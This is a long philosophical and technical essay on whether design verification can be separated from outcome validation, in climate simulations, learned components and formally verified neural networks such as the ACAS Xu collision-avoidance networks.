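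Akio Arakawa fixed this problem in the 1960s. It came from the term that describes how the flow carries its own swirling motion, or vorticity, from place to place. This term can be written as arithmetic on a grid in several ways, all equivalent in the limit of very small cells. Arakawa showed that a particular average of three of them keeps the flow's total kinetic energy and total squared vorticity constant. Since the total energy can't grow, the computed flow can't blow up the way Phillips's did.

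Johannes Lenhard, a philosopher of science, discussed this case in a 2007 paper that both the Stanford Encyclopedia and Pronskikh cite. The real atmosphere doesn't conserve kinetic energy, because friction turns some of it into heat. On Lenhard's reading, Arakawa put a false assumption into the model to control a numerical error, and the simulations' success justified it afterwards. Pronskikh agrees that the operator conflicts with experience and physical law, but replies that programmers can still verify that they coded it correctly.

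The Arakawa example is weaker evidence than either side suggests. The equation for frictionless two-dimensional flow conserves both of Arakawa's totals exactly. Cruder schemes lost this property, and Arakawa restored it. Modellers can represent friction with a separate term. He could prove what his scheme does with algebra, without any weather data. Numerical needs certainly influenced the choice of scheme, as Winsberg would expect, but Arakawa seems more like the engineer who derived 0.997 from the handbook than the one who fitted it to the thermometer. Winsberg's claim is much stronger where modellers fit by trial and error.

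### Does a model have any content before its parameters are set?

Lenhard (2016), in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, examines this kind of fitting, and his argument would apply even if computers could solve every equation perfectly. In a climate model, the large-scale motion of the air follows accepted physics. Clouds are harder to represent this way because they depend on processes that range in scale from molecules to many kilometres, and much of this is too small for the grid. Modellers therefore represent the combined effect of the small processes with a simplified formula that contains adjustable numbers, a method called parameterisation. A cloud scheme typically has more than two dozen such parameters, and most have no clear physical meaning, so nobody can look them up as the engineer looked up α for iron. Modellers choose the values by running the whole model and checking whether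 it produces, for example, the right cloud cover over the tropics.

Lenhard argues that a cloud scheme without parameter values is neither adequate nor inadequate, because it doesn't yet represent or predict anything. Modellers choose those values by looking at the model's outcomes, so they can't establish that the model is internally correct before they ask whether it is the right model of the world.

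Tuning also makes it hard to tell what any one part of the model is doing. Modellers adjust one parameter while holding the others fixed, and they judge the result by the behaviour of the whole model. A parameter in the cloud scheme can therefore compensate for a bug or a gap elsewhere. This can hold back better science, because a new cloud scheme with sounder physics has to compete with an old one that modellers have spent years tuning to the rest of the model.

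Lenhard finds the same thing in fields with excellent theories. Chemists use density functional theory to calculate how electrons behave in molecules. Versions with few adjustable parameters worked for simple crystals but were too inaccurate for chemistry. The theory spread among chemists around 1990, once they could include and adjust more parameters, but the added parameters made it hard to explain why the new versions predicted so well.

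He also describes programmers' "kluges", clumsy fixes that work for no principled reason. Researchers at one engineering laboratory he visited were simulating an absorption column, a tall steel vessel for chemical reactions. Their model included commercial software whose code they couldn't read and which people in the field knew to be poor. They changed their own code around it until the whole simulation ran as expected in known cases. A reviewer who checked those changes against chemical theory would find no justification for them, yet removing them would make the simulation worse.

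Jebeile and Ardourel reply that modellers can alternate between verification and validation while they look for good parameter values, then fix the values and do each again separately. This works well for the narrow sense of verification. Code verification doesn't need realistic values, so the engineer can test her program on manufactured problems with the cooling rate k set to 3 or 17, whatever its real value. Solution verification does depend on the values. With steps of 0.1, for example, her error at t = 1 is 0.019 when k is 1 and 0.028 when k is 2. But she can estimate the error again after each change.

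The reply works less well if design verification also includes checking whether the assumptions are sound in theory. Modellers who have tuned a cloud scheme can show that the computer solves the tuned equations accurately, but their only justification for the tuned values is that the model's outcomes look better with them.

This problem is more serious when the parameters give more freedom. For any value of k, the equation dy/dt = −ky implies that a disc in steady air loses the same share of its excess heat every minute. If a disc lost a third of that heat in the first minute and half of the remainder in the second, no choice of k could make the equation correct. A formula with two dozen free parameters rules out far fewer results. This fits Lenhard's conclusion that holism comes in degrees.

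### Two questions, even if modellers ask them together

Frigg and Reiss, in *The Philosophy of Simulation*, think that simulation raises few new philosophical problems. In their view there are two familiar questions: whether the computer's answer is close enough to the true solution, and whether the model represents its target correctly. The first is mathematical, while the second arises just as much for a model solved with pencil and paper. They point out that mathematicians who use computers to study fractals face only the first question, so the two must be different.

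Frigg and Reiss agree with Winsberg that, in practice, verification and validation are not distinct activities carried out by different people at different times with different methods. But they think the two questions are still worth asking separately. If a simulation fails to match the data, a calculation error needs a different fix from bad assumptions. If it does match, the modeller usually wants to apply it where there are no data. She has better reason to trust it there if she knows that the equations and the solution are each sound than if she knows only that together they fit the data.

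The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry includes the objection that whether a solution is "close enough to be useful" is a practical question, not a purely mathematical one. Frigg and Reiss had partly anticipated this. They accept that what counts as close enough may depend on the context, but argue that once someone has set the standard, whether the solution meets it is a mathematical question. This seems right, provided that whoever sets the standard hasn't first looked at which errors improve the fit.

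It doesn't follow that anyone can answer the two questions separately in practice, and Frigg and Reiss don't claim that it does. They concede that the Duhem problem takes a new form in simulation. If a pencil-and-paper model fails and the algebra is correct, the modelling assumptions must be at fault, but if a computational model fails, the algorithm may be at fault instead.

### How much can mathematics and logic establish?

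The philosopher Margaret Morrison is more optimistic about practice. In *Reconstructing Reality* (2015), which Jebeile and Ardourel discuss, she argues that Winsberg exaggerates the entanglement. She describes verification as a structured method in which modellers identify and measure particular kinds of error and show that the numerical scheme is stable and consistent. They deliberately deal with numerical errors before comparing the results with data. Winsberg describes verification more as a collection of improvised tricks that modellers keep because they get good results.

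Morrison admits that discretisation errors are particularly hard to estimate and that verification and validation are not completely independent, since modellers who validate a simulation rely on their earlier judgment that the numerical scheme is accurate. This dependence is harmless. The engineer also had to estimate her numerical error before she could interpret the thermometer, but she didn't use the thermometer to make that estimate.

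One of her criticisms may misread Winsberg. She takes him to infer from past failures of numerical methods that the methods are weak, and replies that people's mistakes don't show this. A reviewer of Jebeile and Ardourel's paper doubted that Winsberg reasons this way. Lenhard thinks her arguments don't apply to his point about parameters. He seems to be right, because a stable and consistent scheme can solve a badly tuned equation very accurately.

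Jebeile and Ardourel agree with Morrison for some fields and with Winsberg for others. They also add a kind of evidence that neither had emphasised, formal methods, in which computer scientists use logic to prove that a program has some property. For example, a short program computes n to the power m by starting with r = 1 and i = m. While i is not zero, it multiplies r by n and subtracts 1 from i. The proof uses the quantity r × n^i, which equals n^m at the start. Each pass multiplies r by n and removes one factor of n from n^i, so the quantity doesn't change. When the program stops, i is 0 and the quantity is r, so r equals n^m. This proves that the program works for every pair of non-negative whole numbers, without running it.

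Software tools can now find such proofs for large programs. One of them, Astrée, proved that the main flight-control software of the Airbus A340, which has 132,000 lines of code, could not have any run-time error, such as a division by zero. This guarantee is valuable, but a program without such errors can still compute the wrong thing.

### The storm-surge mesh and the survey

Jebeile and Ardourel's main example is ADCIRC, a model of ocean circulation that the US Army Corps of Engineers uses to study flooding from hurricanes. The model divides sea and land into a mesh of triangles (1,224,714 in the case they describe) and calculates the height and speed of the water across it. If the triangles don't fit together properly, the results can't be trusted. In 2018, Baugh and Altuntas used a tool called Alloy to check properties of the mesh.

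A user of Alloy describes a structure in logic and states a property it should have, and the tool searches for a counterexample. Baugh and Altuntas asked whether a mesh that obeys the rules could have a "cut point", a single corner that alone holds two parts together. Alloy found none, and the search took less than a minute on a laptop. They also examined when a triangle should change from dry to wet, and whether a run on part of the mesh gives the same results as a run on all of it.

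Alloy searches every case up to a size that the user chooses. If it finds no counterexample, there are none within those bounds, but larger ones are still possible. One mesh that Jebeile and Ardourel reproduce from the study has three triangles and five corners. People who use such tools generally expect a design mistake to show up in some small case. That expectation is often reasonable, but it isn't a proof about a mesh with more than a million triangles.

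Jebeile and Ardourel stress that formal methods helped with ADCIRC even though its equations are non-linear. This is true, but it answers only part of Winsberg's argument. He doubts that modellers can show that their output is close to the true solution of non-linear equations. Baugh and Altuntas checked whether the mesh is well formed and whether parts of the program follow the right rules. A program could pass all of these checks and still calculate a surge half a metre too high because the triangles in its mesh are too large. So the case is a good example of design verification without outcome data, but it does not resolve the hardest part of solution verification.

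Jebeile and Ardourel cite a survey by Padilla and colleagues (2017) of 283 people who work in modelling and simulation. The most common approach to verification was systematic trial and error, which 35.8% said they relied on, followed by formal verification at 21.2%. Modellers formally verified 30.5% of system-dynamics models, which track stocks and flows, but only 13.8% of agent-based models, which simulate many interacting individuals. Of the agent-based models, 38.7% got only a visual inspection. Modellers had submitted 11% of the formally verified models to an outside body for accreditation, compared with 1% of those checked by trial and error.

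Jebeile and Ardourel suspect that some respondents counted ordinary software tools as formal methods, which would make the 21.2% figure too high. One survey also can't show that the use of formal methods is growing, so for that claim they rely on rising numbers of publications about one formal technique and on reports from industry. The survey does support their more modest claim that practice differs between fields, with formal verification more common in defence, healthcare and business than in science and engineering.

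Jebeile and Ardourel conclude that separability depends on the field, especially on whether mistakes there would be dangerous. Winsberg has moved some way towards their view. In a 2018 book on climate science, he grants that the verification and validation framework more or less applies in some engineering, and mentions engineers who told him that it is essential for simulations used to assure the safety of nuclear weapons. Those simulations are neither simple nor linear, so complexity alone can't determine whether the checks can be separated. High stakes can't determine it either, because a great deal depends on climate models, and Jebeile and Ardourel accept that Winsberg is right about those. Danger gives people a reason to do separate checks, but whether they can do them depends on the theory and data they have.

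### Leaving verified parts alone

Pronskikh, a physicist at the American particle-physics laboratory Fermilab, distinguishes models of elementary processes, such as a particle hitting a nucleus, from simulations of large systems that contain them, such as a particle accelerator. Modellers can often verify an elementary model against an exact solution or an independent program, and test it on data of its own. He advises those who build the large simulation to then leave the elementary model unchanged, even if adjusting it could improve the overall fit.

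For example, suppose physicists simulate how much heat a particle beam deposits in a collimator, a block that absorbs stray particles, and the result differs slightly from the measured heat. They could probably remove the difference by changing the density of the nucleus in the underlying model, but the model would then be wrong for other particles, energies and materials. Pronskikh gives the same advice about weather. Meteorologists should validate their cloud model on data about clouds and their model of a weather front on data about fronts, and they shouldn't adjust the cloud model to improve the front model's results.

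A model whose parts are set separately may fit the available data less well than one tuned as a whole, and he accepts this drawback. He expects the separately set model to predict better in new conditions, for the same reason that the engineer's prediction for the windy day improved when she removed the numerical error before calibrating.

The advice helps only if the parts have data of their own. The real disagreement between Pronskikh and Lenhard is over whether they do. Pronskikh assumes that meteorologists can settle the parameters of a cloud model by observing clouds. Lenhard says that many of these parameters have no physical meaning outside the larger model, so observing clouds could not settle them. Both are probably right about some parameters, and Pronskikh concedes that separation is not always feasible.

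His other suggestion is to simulate the same system with two or more different models. Accelerator physicists can use MAD, a program for designing the beam's path, and Synergia, which simulates how the particles in the beam affect one another. These programs make very different assumptions about the accelerator, so agreement between them is some evidence against an error in either, but not against an error in the theory of electromagnetism they share. That theory is extremely well tested, but shared errors are a greater concern with climate models that have borrowed from one another.

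### Three conditions of separation

Much of this dispute becomes easier once we distinguish how scientists develop a model from how they finally justify trusting it. Scientists plainly interleave the two activities, verifying a little, validating a little and going back to change the model, and Frigg and Reiss, Jebeile and Ardourel, and Winsberg all agree about this. It is a separate question whether the final reasons for trusting the design are independent of the final reasons for trusting the outcomes. An engineer may spend a year going back and forth and still have independent reasons, provided she ends with a fixed program, a fresh set of verification results and a test on data she has never used. Interleaving undermines that independence if the only justification for some feature of the design is that the outcomes improved.

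Three conditions, each of which responds to a point in the debate, make it possible to judge this.

1. **The standard is fixed without outcome data.** The theory, equations, parameter values and tolerance that the checker uses must have support other than the outcomes they are meant to predict. This answers Lenhard's point about tuned parameters and Winsberg's claim about equations that offset errors. It also supplies what Frigg and Reiss need when they say that mathematics can decide the matter once somebody has set the standard.
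2. **The check is made without outcome data.** The checker must compare the system with the standard by proof, calculation or inspection, and not by seeing whether the results look right. This answers Winsberg's main argument, that modellers fall back on overall success. Morrison's numerical methods and Jebeile and Ardourel's formal ones show how to meet it, at least in part.
3. **Nobody changes the checked system afterwards.** If someone does, they must repeat the check on the new version. This answers the cycle of adjustment that Winsberg describes, and it comes from Pronskikh's advice about verified models and from Jebeile and Ardourel's reply to Lenhard.

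The conditions can hold for one part of a system and fail for another. The mesh in ADCIRC can meet all three because the rules for a well-formed mesh come from geometry, Alloy can check them without flood records, and engineers can leave the mesh unchanged afterwards. A tuned cloud scheme can meet the second and third, since programmers can check the code against the tuned equations and then freeze it, but it fails the first because the values in those equations came from the outcomes. A climate model may contain both kinds of part, so a reviewer who hears that "the model has been verified" needs to ask which parts were verified and against what.

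A check can also meet all three conditions and still be weak. The engineer's program that stopped one step early passed an order-of-accuracy test that met them, despite the bug. A reviewer can use the conditions to decide whether evidence about the design can count in addition to evidence about outcomes, but how much it should count depends on how likely the check was to find a fault.

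## What is there to verify in the design of a learned system?

Climate modellers adjust about two dozen numbers in a cloud scheme based on the model's results. Training sets every weight in a learned system this way. We can compare the pedestrian detector with the brake-disc simulation part by part to find out how much of the design is left to check.

| Simulation | Learned system | Standard for the learned part | Can anyone check it without outcome data? |
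|---|---|---|---|
| Governing theory | Task description | What users need | Partly |
| Equations | Architecture (the network's shape) | A few properties that follow from the task | Partly |
| Discretisation | Training objective | The priorities in the task description | Partly |
| Code | Training code and data handling | The intended algorithm and the data plan | Yes |
| Parameters | Weights | None except the training data | No |
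| Output | Behaviour | Observations | No, this is outcome validation |

### The parts around the weights

The theory of heat predicts how untested discs will behave, whereas a task description such as "put a box around every person" only states what the developers want. A reviewer can still find gaps in the description, for instance if it doesn't specify whether a cyclist counts as a person.

Developers usually choose an architecture because it scored well on a validation set, so most of the case for it comes from outcomes. A few properties have better support because designers can prove them from the design. For example, an object detector given the mirror image of a street should produce the mirror image of the original bounding boxes. A designer can guarantee this by running the network on both versions of each image and combining the results. The proof is short and holds whatever the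 weights are.

The training objective resembles discretisation because it replaces what people want with something a computer can calculate. Nobody can calculate how well a detector will do on every future street, so the training algorithm minimises an average penalty on labelled images. A reviewer can see from the formula alone whether it penalises a missed pedestrian more than a false alarm. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, recommends setting such penalties according to how much harm a mistake would do in each scenario.

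Training code is the easiest part to verify. Suppose a network has one weight w, outputs wx for an input x, and is trained to reduce the penalty (wx − y)², where y is the right answer. With x = 2, y = 3 and w = 1, the slope of the penalty with respect to w is 2x(wx − y) = −4. A programmer can check the slope the code computes by raising w to 1.001, which lowers the penalty from 1 to 0.996004, a slope of about −3.996. If the code gave −2, it would be missing a factor of 2. The network's behaviour would probably not reveal this bug, because the slope would still have the right sign and training would just take smaller steps. A reviewer can check data handling in similar ways, for example by comparing lists of files to see whether any test images are also in the training set.

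### Training is calibration

The engineer's cooling program, with steps of 0.1, is in effect a network with one weight, the cooling rate k. A training algorithm would run it, square the difference between its answer and the measured 0.3499, and change k to make the square smaller. With k starting at 0.5, the program gives 0.5987, so the algorithm raises k until it settles at 0.997, the value the engineer got by calibration. She could tell this value was wrong because k stands for a physical quantity, and a handbook gave her its true value.

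Nobody could write such a handbook for a detector. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. A layer of 256 units therefore has about 10^507 equivalent arrangements, and no single weight has a correct value. Rathkopf (2026) adds in *From Hallucination to Reliability* that it is unclear whether individual parameters in a deep network represent anything at all. Scientists can't trace a network's error to one parameter and correct it there, as they often can in a traditional model.

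A standard would therefore have to state what function the weights should jointly compute. Since the training data are the only detailed statement of that function, the weights fail the first condition of separation. The second condition, a check made without outcome data, then can't help because the checker has nothing to compare the weights with. Developers can meet the third condition by freezing the weights. However, the National Academies expect systems that work in open environments to need retraining whenever they encounter something new, and each retraining can change every weight. Proofs about trained networks and interpretability research examine the finished weights directly, but they also need a specification.

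The training code and the data plan can meet all three conditions. Verifying them shows that the developers carried out the intended calibration correctly, but it doesn't show what the calibration produced.

### Training data as a partial specification

A conventional component has a written specification. The National Academies describe the specification of a learned component as its set of training examples, each giving the right output for one input. Such a specification is always incomplete, because even 10-by-10-pixel images in 256 shades of grey have about 10^241 possibilities. Developers have to assume that inputs between the training examples should get outputs between theirs, but networks don't always behave that way.

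Many different rules can fit the same examples. The developers of one system for telling bears from dogs found that it relied on snow in the background. If the bears in the training photographs usually stand in snow, a network that detects snow satisfies most of the specification.

Developers can improve on this by specifying the data. The National Academies suggest dividing the operating domain, the range of conditions in which people will use the system, into scenarios, and stating how much data each needs and how the examples should vary. A reviewer can then count the images of wheelchair users at dusk, for example, without running the network. Another of their suggestions fits less well with the conditions of separation, because it makes the accuracy target depend partly on what the component has already achieved. Designers first train on exploratory data, plot how accuracy rises with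 the amount of data, and use the curve to choose the target. If they followed Sargent's advice to fix the acceptable accuracy before development, they would instead derive it from the car's stopping distance and the claim in the safety case.

If developers collect one set of images and split it at random, the training and test sets will have the same faults. Suppose the people who label the images overlook 3% of pedestrians, mostly those half hidden behind vans. A detector that learned to miss exactly those pedestrians would get a perfect score, while one that found them would score lower because the test would count them as false alarms. The test measures how well the network learned the specification, so it can't reveal that the specification is wrong. Simulation engineers face the same problem when a model and its data share an error.

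*The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) separates three things that a single test score does not distinguish: what the model has learned, what the training and test data contain, and what the real system requires. Conventional evaluation mostly compares the first two. To account for the third, the National Academies want a separate verification and validation team to write its own data requirements and collect its own data. If several teams write requirements independently and largely agree, that is some evidence that the requirements are right, though the teams could still all overlook something. A detector also needs a way to recognise objects unlike any it trained on, and developers can test this only on unfamiliar objects that they have thought of. The National Academies accept that nobody can check before deployment whether those objects are typical of the ones the car will encounter.

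### Could learning theory supply a standard?

For simulations, the Lax theorem connects the arithmetic a computer does to the equation the engineer cares about. Learning theory has results with a similar role, called generalisation bounds. They limit how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, state one of them:

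R ≤ R̂ + Δ × √[(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

R̂ is the network's average error on n training examples, and R is its expected error on new ones. Each error lies between 0 and Δ, and L is the number of bits it takes to write the network down. The inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the training examples are drawn independently from the same source as the new data.

The proof starts with a network chosen before seeing the data. The chance that its training error is more than ε below its expected error is at most exp(−2nε²/Δ²). But training picks a network after seeing the data, from an enormous number of candidates, and some will have low training error by luck. Theorists therefore divide the permitted chance of failure, δ, among all the candidates. A network that takes L bits to describe gets a share of δ × 2^(−L), and the shares add up to no more than δ as long as no description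 is the beginning of another. Setting exp(−2nε²/Δ²) equal to this share and solving for ε gives the second term of the bound.

Suppose the detector has 20 million weights of 32 bits each, so that L is 640 million, and its developers have a million training images. If Δ is 1 and δ is 1%, the second term is 14.9, which limits the error rate only to about 1,490%. Theorists call such a bound vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100%. To reduce the term to 0.05, the developers would need 89 billion training images, or a way to describe the network in about 7,200 bits, which is less than a kilobyte. They can get a much tighter bound by testing the finished detector on 50,000 images that had no part in choosing it, because L then drops out of the formula and the margin is 0.007.

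Much of the work on tighter bounds involves finding shorter descriptions. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) recounts the progress since 2017, when Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound. A compression method from 2022 guaranteed an error rate of at most 40.9% for MobileViT, an image classifier, on the standard ImageNet collection. The paper also points out that many such guarantees apply only to a compressed or randomised version of the network, not to the one the developers trained.

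Qiu and colleagues obtained the tightest bounds so far for language models with billions of weights. In their method, a "teacher" network trains on real text while a "student" network generates candidate passages. The teacher picks one, and the student trains on it. Anyone with the same random-number generator can reproduce the candidates, so a description of the student only has to record which candidate the teacher picked at each step. This takes very few bits when the two networks nearly agree. For models with 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of training text per weight, the description took about one bit per weight, compared with four for the previous best method. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this reduces the main term in their version of the bound from 1.5 to about 0.4, on a scale where guessing at random scores 10.8. The guarantee covers the student but not the teacher, which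 a developer may want to deploy instead.

Other researchers have applied bounds to later stages of development. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compresses only the change that further training makes to a finished language model, which can be encoded in far fewer bits than the whole model. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives bounds for models that grade other models' answers and again assumes independent examples from one source.

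Even a very tight bound would not supply the missing standard. One of its terms is the training error, which is an outcome, and the bound doesn't specify how the network should work. It also limits only the average error, so a detector with an error rate of 1% could make most of its mistakes on wheelchair users. And it doesn't apply once the car drives somewhere unlike the streets in the training images. An engineer can check the conditions of the Lax theorem from the equations and the scheme, but checking that future streets will resemble past ones requires observing the streets.

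### Learned clouds in a warmer climate

Some learned components have much more theory around them than a pedestrian detector. For example, a neural network can replace the cloud scheme in a climate model. Its inputs and outputs are physical quantities, and known physical laws connect them.

Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine (2018), in *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models*, used a global model with a small, detailed cloud simulation inside each column of its grid. They trained a network of about half a million weights on some 140 million samples from one year of that model's output. The network predicted how clouds and radiation would heat and moisten the air in a column, given its temperature, humidity and wind. The network then replaced the detailed simulation and ran about 20 times faster. Over five simulated years, it closely reproduced the average climate and the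 frequency of extreme rain.

Rasp and colleagues then changed the sea temperatures. When they made some regions up to 3 degrees warmer and others cooler, the model still ran well, with errors of less than a degree in the lower atmosphere. When they warmed the whole ocean by 4 degrees, it failed. The tropical rain belt blurred, unrealistic heating patterns appeared, and temperatures in the stratosphere were far off. A second network, trained only on the warmer climate, failed near the poles of the cooler one, where temperatures fell below any it had trained on. A third, trained on half a year of each climate, worked in both and at the temperatures in between.

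This case also shows the limits of a generalisation bound. With half a million 32-bit weights and 140 million samples, the second term of the bound is about 0.2 on an error scale from 0 to 1. That would not be vacuous if the samples were independent, but neighbouring columns of air are not independent. Even a valid bound would have covered only the climate of the training data.

### Kawamleh's argument

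In *Can Machines Learn How Clouds Work?* (2021), the philosopher Suzanne Kawamleh used this failure to argue that learned components make climate predictions less reliable. According to Kawamleh, a traditional cloud scheme represents physical processes indirectly, through assumptions that scientists can test separately. One common assumption was that tall clouds form only where the air is unstable. Observations published in 1979 showed that instability and cloud activity were inversely related, so scientists had reason to place less trust in models that used this assumption, however well their output fitted the data.

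A network contains no such assumption to test. Kawamleh concludes that scientists can evaluate it only by how well its output fits, and that good fit is weak evidence because training is designed to produce it. The detailed cloud simulation that Rasp and colleagues used to train their network also has tuned parameters. A good match might therefore reflect learned physics, the network's training, the simulation's earlier tuning, or luck. She lists four studies in which learned components failed to generalise beyond their training data, and attributes the failures to the absence of any representation of physical processes.

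Kawamleh's point about checking seems right. The assumption about unstable air was a standard with independent support, and a network has nothing comparable. Her explanation of the failures is weaker. Rasp and colleagues' third network represented processes no better than the first, yet it worked in the warmer climate, so a lack of warm training data is enough to explain the failures. Kawamleh doesn't discuss the third network. She also calls the failure overfitting, but an overfitted network does badly on new data of the same kind, and the first network did well on five new years of data from the climate it was trained on.

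She could fairly reply that nobody has data from a world 4 degrees warmer. The third network's warm data came from a simulation, and Liu and O'Gorman (2025) acknowledge in *CERA* that scientists can hardly validate such simulations against observations. *Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering* (2025) describes a network with the same limits. When trained on the present climate, it lost accuracy at 4 degrees of warming, while a version trained on the warmer climate did well in both. Training on warm data solves the network's problem, but it relies on another model's predictions of that climate.

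### Building physics into the network

One response to Kawamleh is to put theory into the network's structure. *A Framework for Hybrid Physics-AI Coupled Ocean Models* (2025) recommends having networks predict the flows between layers, rather than the change in each layer separately, as many networks do. Suppose a network predicts that 5 units of heat move from the bottom layer to the middle one, and 2 from the middle to the top. The bottom, middle and top layers then change by −5, +3 and +2, which add up to zero. The total heat stays the same whatever flows the network predicts, because heat that leaves one layer enters another.

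Proving that a network's architecture conserves energy is design verification in the full sense. The standard comes from physics, and a few lines of algebra are enough to check it. Because the result holds for every possible setting of the weights, retraining can't undo it. But it rules out very little, since a network could move heat in the wrong direction and still conserve energy. Rasp and colleagues' first network conserved energy approximately without any built-in rule, and correcting its output to make the balance exact did not noticeably change their main results. Its problems in the warmer climate evidently had another cause.

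Theory can also help in choosing the inputs. Air that is 4 degrees warmer can hold roughly 30% more water vapour, so a network that takes the amount of vapour as an input will receive values in warmer air that were not in its training data. Relative humidity, the amount of vapour as a share of the maximum the air can hold, stays in much the same range. Liu and O'Gorman compared three networks on simulated moist air using R², the share of the variation that a network predicts correctly.

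| Inputs | R² in the training climate | R² at 4 degrees warmer |
|---|---|---|
| Raw temperature and water content | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Relative humidity and buoyancy, chosen from physics | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Features that the network learned to keep similar in both climates | 0.75 | 0.53 |

The first two networks perform indistinguishably in the climate they were trained on, so a test on held-out data from that climate could not have shown which would do better under warming. A physicist could have predicted which one would from the choice of inputs. All three networks lost a good deal of accuracy under warming. The third did best, but it needed unlabelled data from the warmer climate, and its results varied more between training runs than those of the physics-based version.

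### Testing hybrid models

A learned component of a climate model can also behave differently once it is connected to the rest of the model, because its output changes the air conditions it receives as input at the next step. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Crowdsourcing the Frontier*, after a public competition in which about 700 teams tried to predict the results of a detailed cloud simulation. They trained 90 networks using six architectures, five of which were inspired by the winning entries, and ran them inside a climate model. Several quite different architectures produced stable runs, which earlier researchers had struggled to get. Giving the networks more input variables improved every architecture's predictions in isolation, but made some of them unstable in the full model.

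The six architectures also made very similar errors. This suggests that the errors come mainly from the data or from how the researchers set up the task, so checking an architecture would not reveal them. It also means that agreement between two such networks is weak evidence that either is right.

*Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (Chen, Leung and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant test of Kawamleh's claim. The model, NeuralGCM, solves the equations for large-scale air motion in the usual way and uses a network for the remaining processes. The network in this version was trained on weather records from 2001 to 2018. Chen and colleagues simulated 36 years with the oceans 2 degrees warmer, and again with them 4 degrees warmer.

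The model didn't collapse as the one from 2018 had. For each degree of ocean warming, rainfall rose by about 4%, against 3.4% in conventional models. Air near the surface warmed by 0.97 degrees per degree of ocean warming in the milder case but by only 0.75 in the hotter one, where conventional models give 1.05. Chen and colleagues call these responses comparable and attribute the shortfall to the model's lack of feedbacks from land, but 0.75 lies well outside the spread of the conventional models. Other results were wrong by the standard of those models, as the southern jet stream moved towards the equator instead of the pole and the air around the tropical stratosphere cooled too much.

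Their explanation for the cooling resembles the example of the bears in the snow. In recent decades the surface has warmed while the stratosphere has cooled, largely because of carbon dioxide and ozone loss. The network received neither carbon dioxide nor ozone as an input, so it probably learned that a warm surface goes with a cold stratosphere. This rule works within the training period, but Chen and colleagues could recognise it as a mistake because they know the physics of the stratosphere. There are no observations of a world as warm as the one in the warm runs, so they had to judge those runs against conventional models, whose cloud schemes are themselves tuned.

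## What can be established by examining the inside of a trained network?

Chen and colleagues inferred from NeuralGCM's behaviour that its network had probably learned a false rule about warm surfaces and cold stratospheres. They could also have looked for the rule in the network itself. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) observes that mathematics and code specify a network completely, so predictions about it fail mainly because people find the network hard to understand.

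Researchers deal with this in two main ways. They can use formal verification to prove that a network meets a specification without understanding how it does so, or they can use mechanistic interpretability to try to understand how.

### Proving a limit on every output

Most of the networks that people have verified use units called ReLUs, short for rectified linear units. A ReLU leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative number into zero. Take a tiny network with one input x, two ReLUs and one output y:

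y = ReLU(x + 0.5) + ReLU(−x + 0.5)

The input x can be anything from −1 to 1, and the specification requires that y never exceed 2. An engineer could test a thousand values of x and find no violation, but she still wouldn't know for certain that the values in between meet the specification.

Bound propagation uses ranges instead of single values. If x lies between −1 and 1, then x + 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so the first ReLU gives a number between 0 and 1.5, and so does the second. Their sum must therefore lie between 0 and 3, which is correct but doesn't prove that y stays at or below 2. The range is too wide because the calculation allows both ReLUs to reach 1.5 together, even though the first reaches it only when x is 1 and the second only when x is −1.

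The engineer can narrow the range by splitting the inputs at x = 0. When x is between 0 and 1, the first ReLU gives 0.5 to 1.5 and the second gives 0 to 0.5, so y is between 0.5 and 2. When x is between −1 and 0, the two ReLUs swap ranges, so y is again between 0.5 and 2. The two halves cover every input, so she has proved that y never exceeds 2.

The true maximum is 1.5, and two more splits, at −0.5 and 0.5, would prove that. But she can also prove it without splitting if she keeps x in the calculation. Between −0.5 and 1.5, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line 0.75(z + 0.5), which joins its two ends. The first ReLU is therefore at most 0.75(1 + x) and the second at most 0.75(1 − x). When she adds these bounds, x cancels out and leaves 1.5. The best current tools combine straight-line bounds like these with splitting.

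In a larger network, a tool can also split on a ReLU, considering separately the network inputs for which the ReLU outputs zero and those for which it passes on the value it receives unchanged. A network with 300 ReLUs could need 2^300 cases, or about 10^90, so the method is practical only if good bounds settle most of them early.

### The collision-avoidance networks

Networks with 300 ReLUs each, trained for a system called ACAS Xu, became the standard test for these methods. ACAS Xu tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its developers calculated the advice from a mathematical model of encounters and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes. People who had to fit the table into certified aircraft hardware worried about its size, so researchers trained 45 networks to replace it in less than three megabytes. Each network takes the distance to the other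 aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five pieces of advice, such as "strong right" or "clear of conflict". The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

Engineers had tested ACAS Xu in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that this was not enough to rule out faults between the tested cases, and wrote a tool to look for proofs. They checked ten properties. The tool took more than five hours to prove that one particular network always advises a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. It also proved for 41 networks that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit when the intruder is distant and much slower. Those 41 proofs took about 110 hours of computing, and the tool ran out of time on the other four networks.

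These networks have a better standard than most learned systems do, because the properties came from knowledge of how aircraft should avoid each other. For one property, Katz and colleagues expected that "clear of conflict" would never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder was distant and slow. The tool found exceptions in 35 of the 36 networks for which it reached a result. The team later accepted this behaviour because the networks have a strong tendency to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. They may have been right to accept it, but the first condition of separation requires a standard that doesn't depend on how the system performed, and here the team reconsidered the standard because of the performance.

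### The 2026 competition

Verification has become much faster since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, needed about two seconds for many of them.

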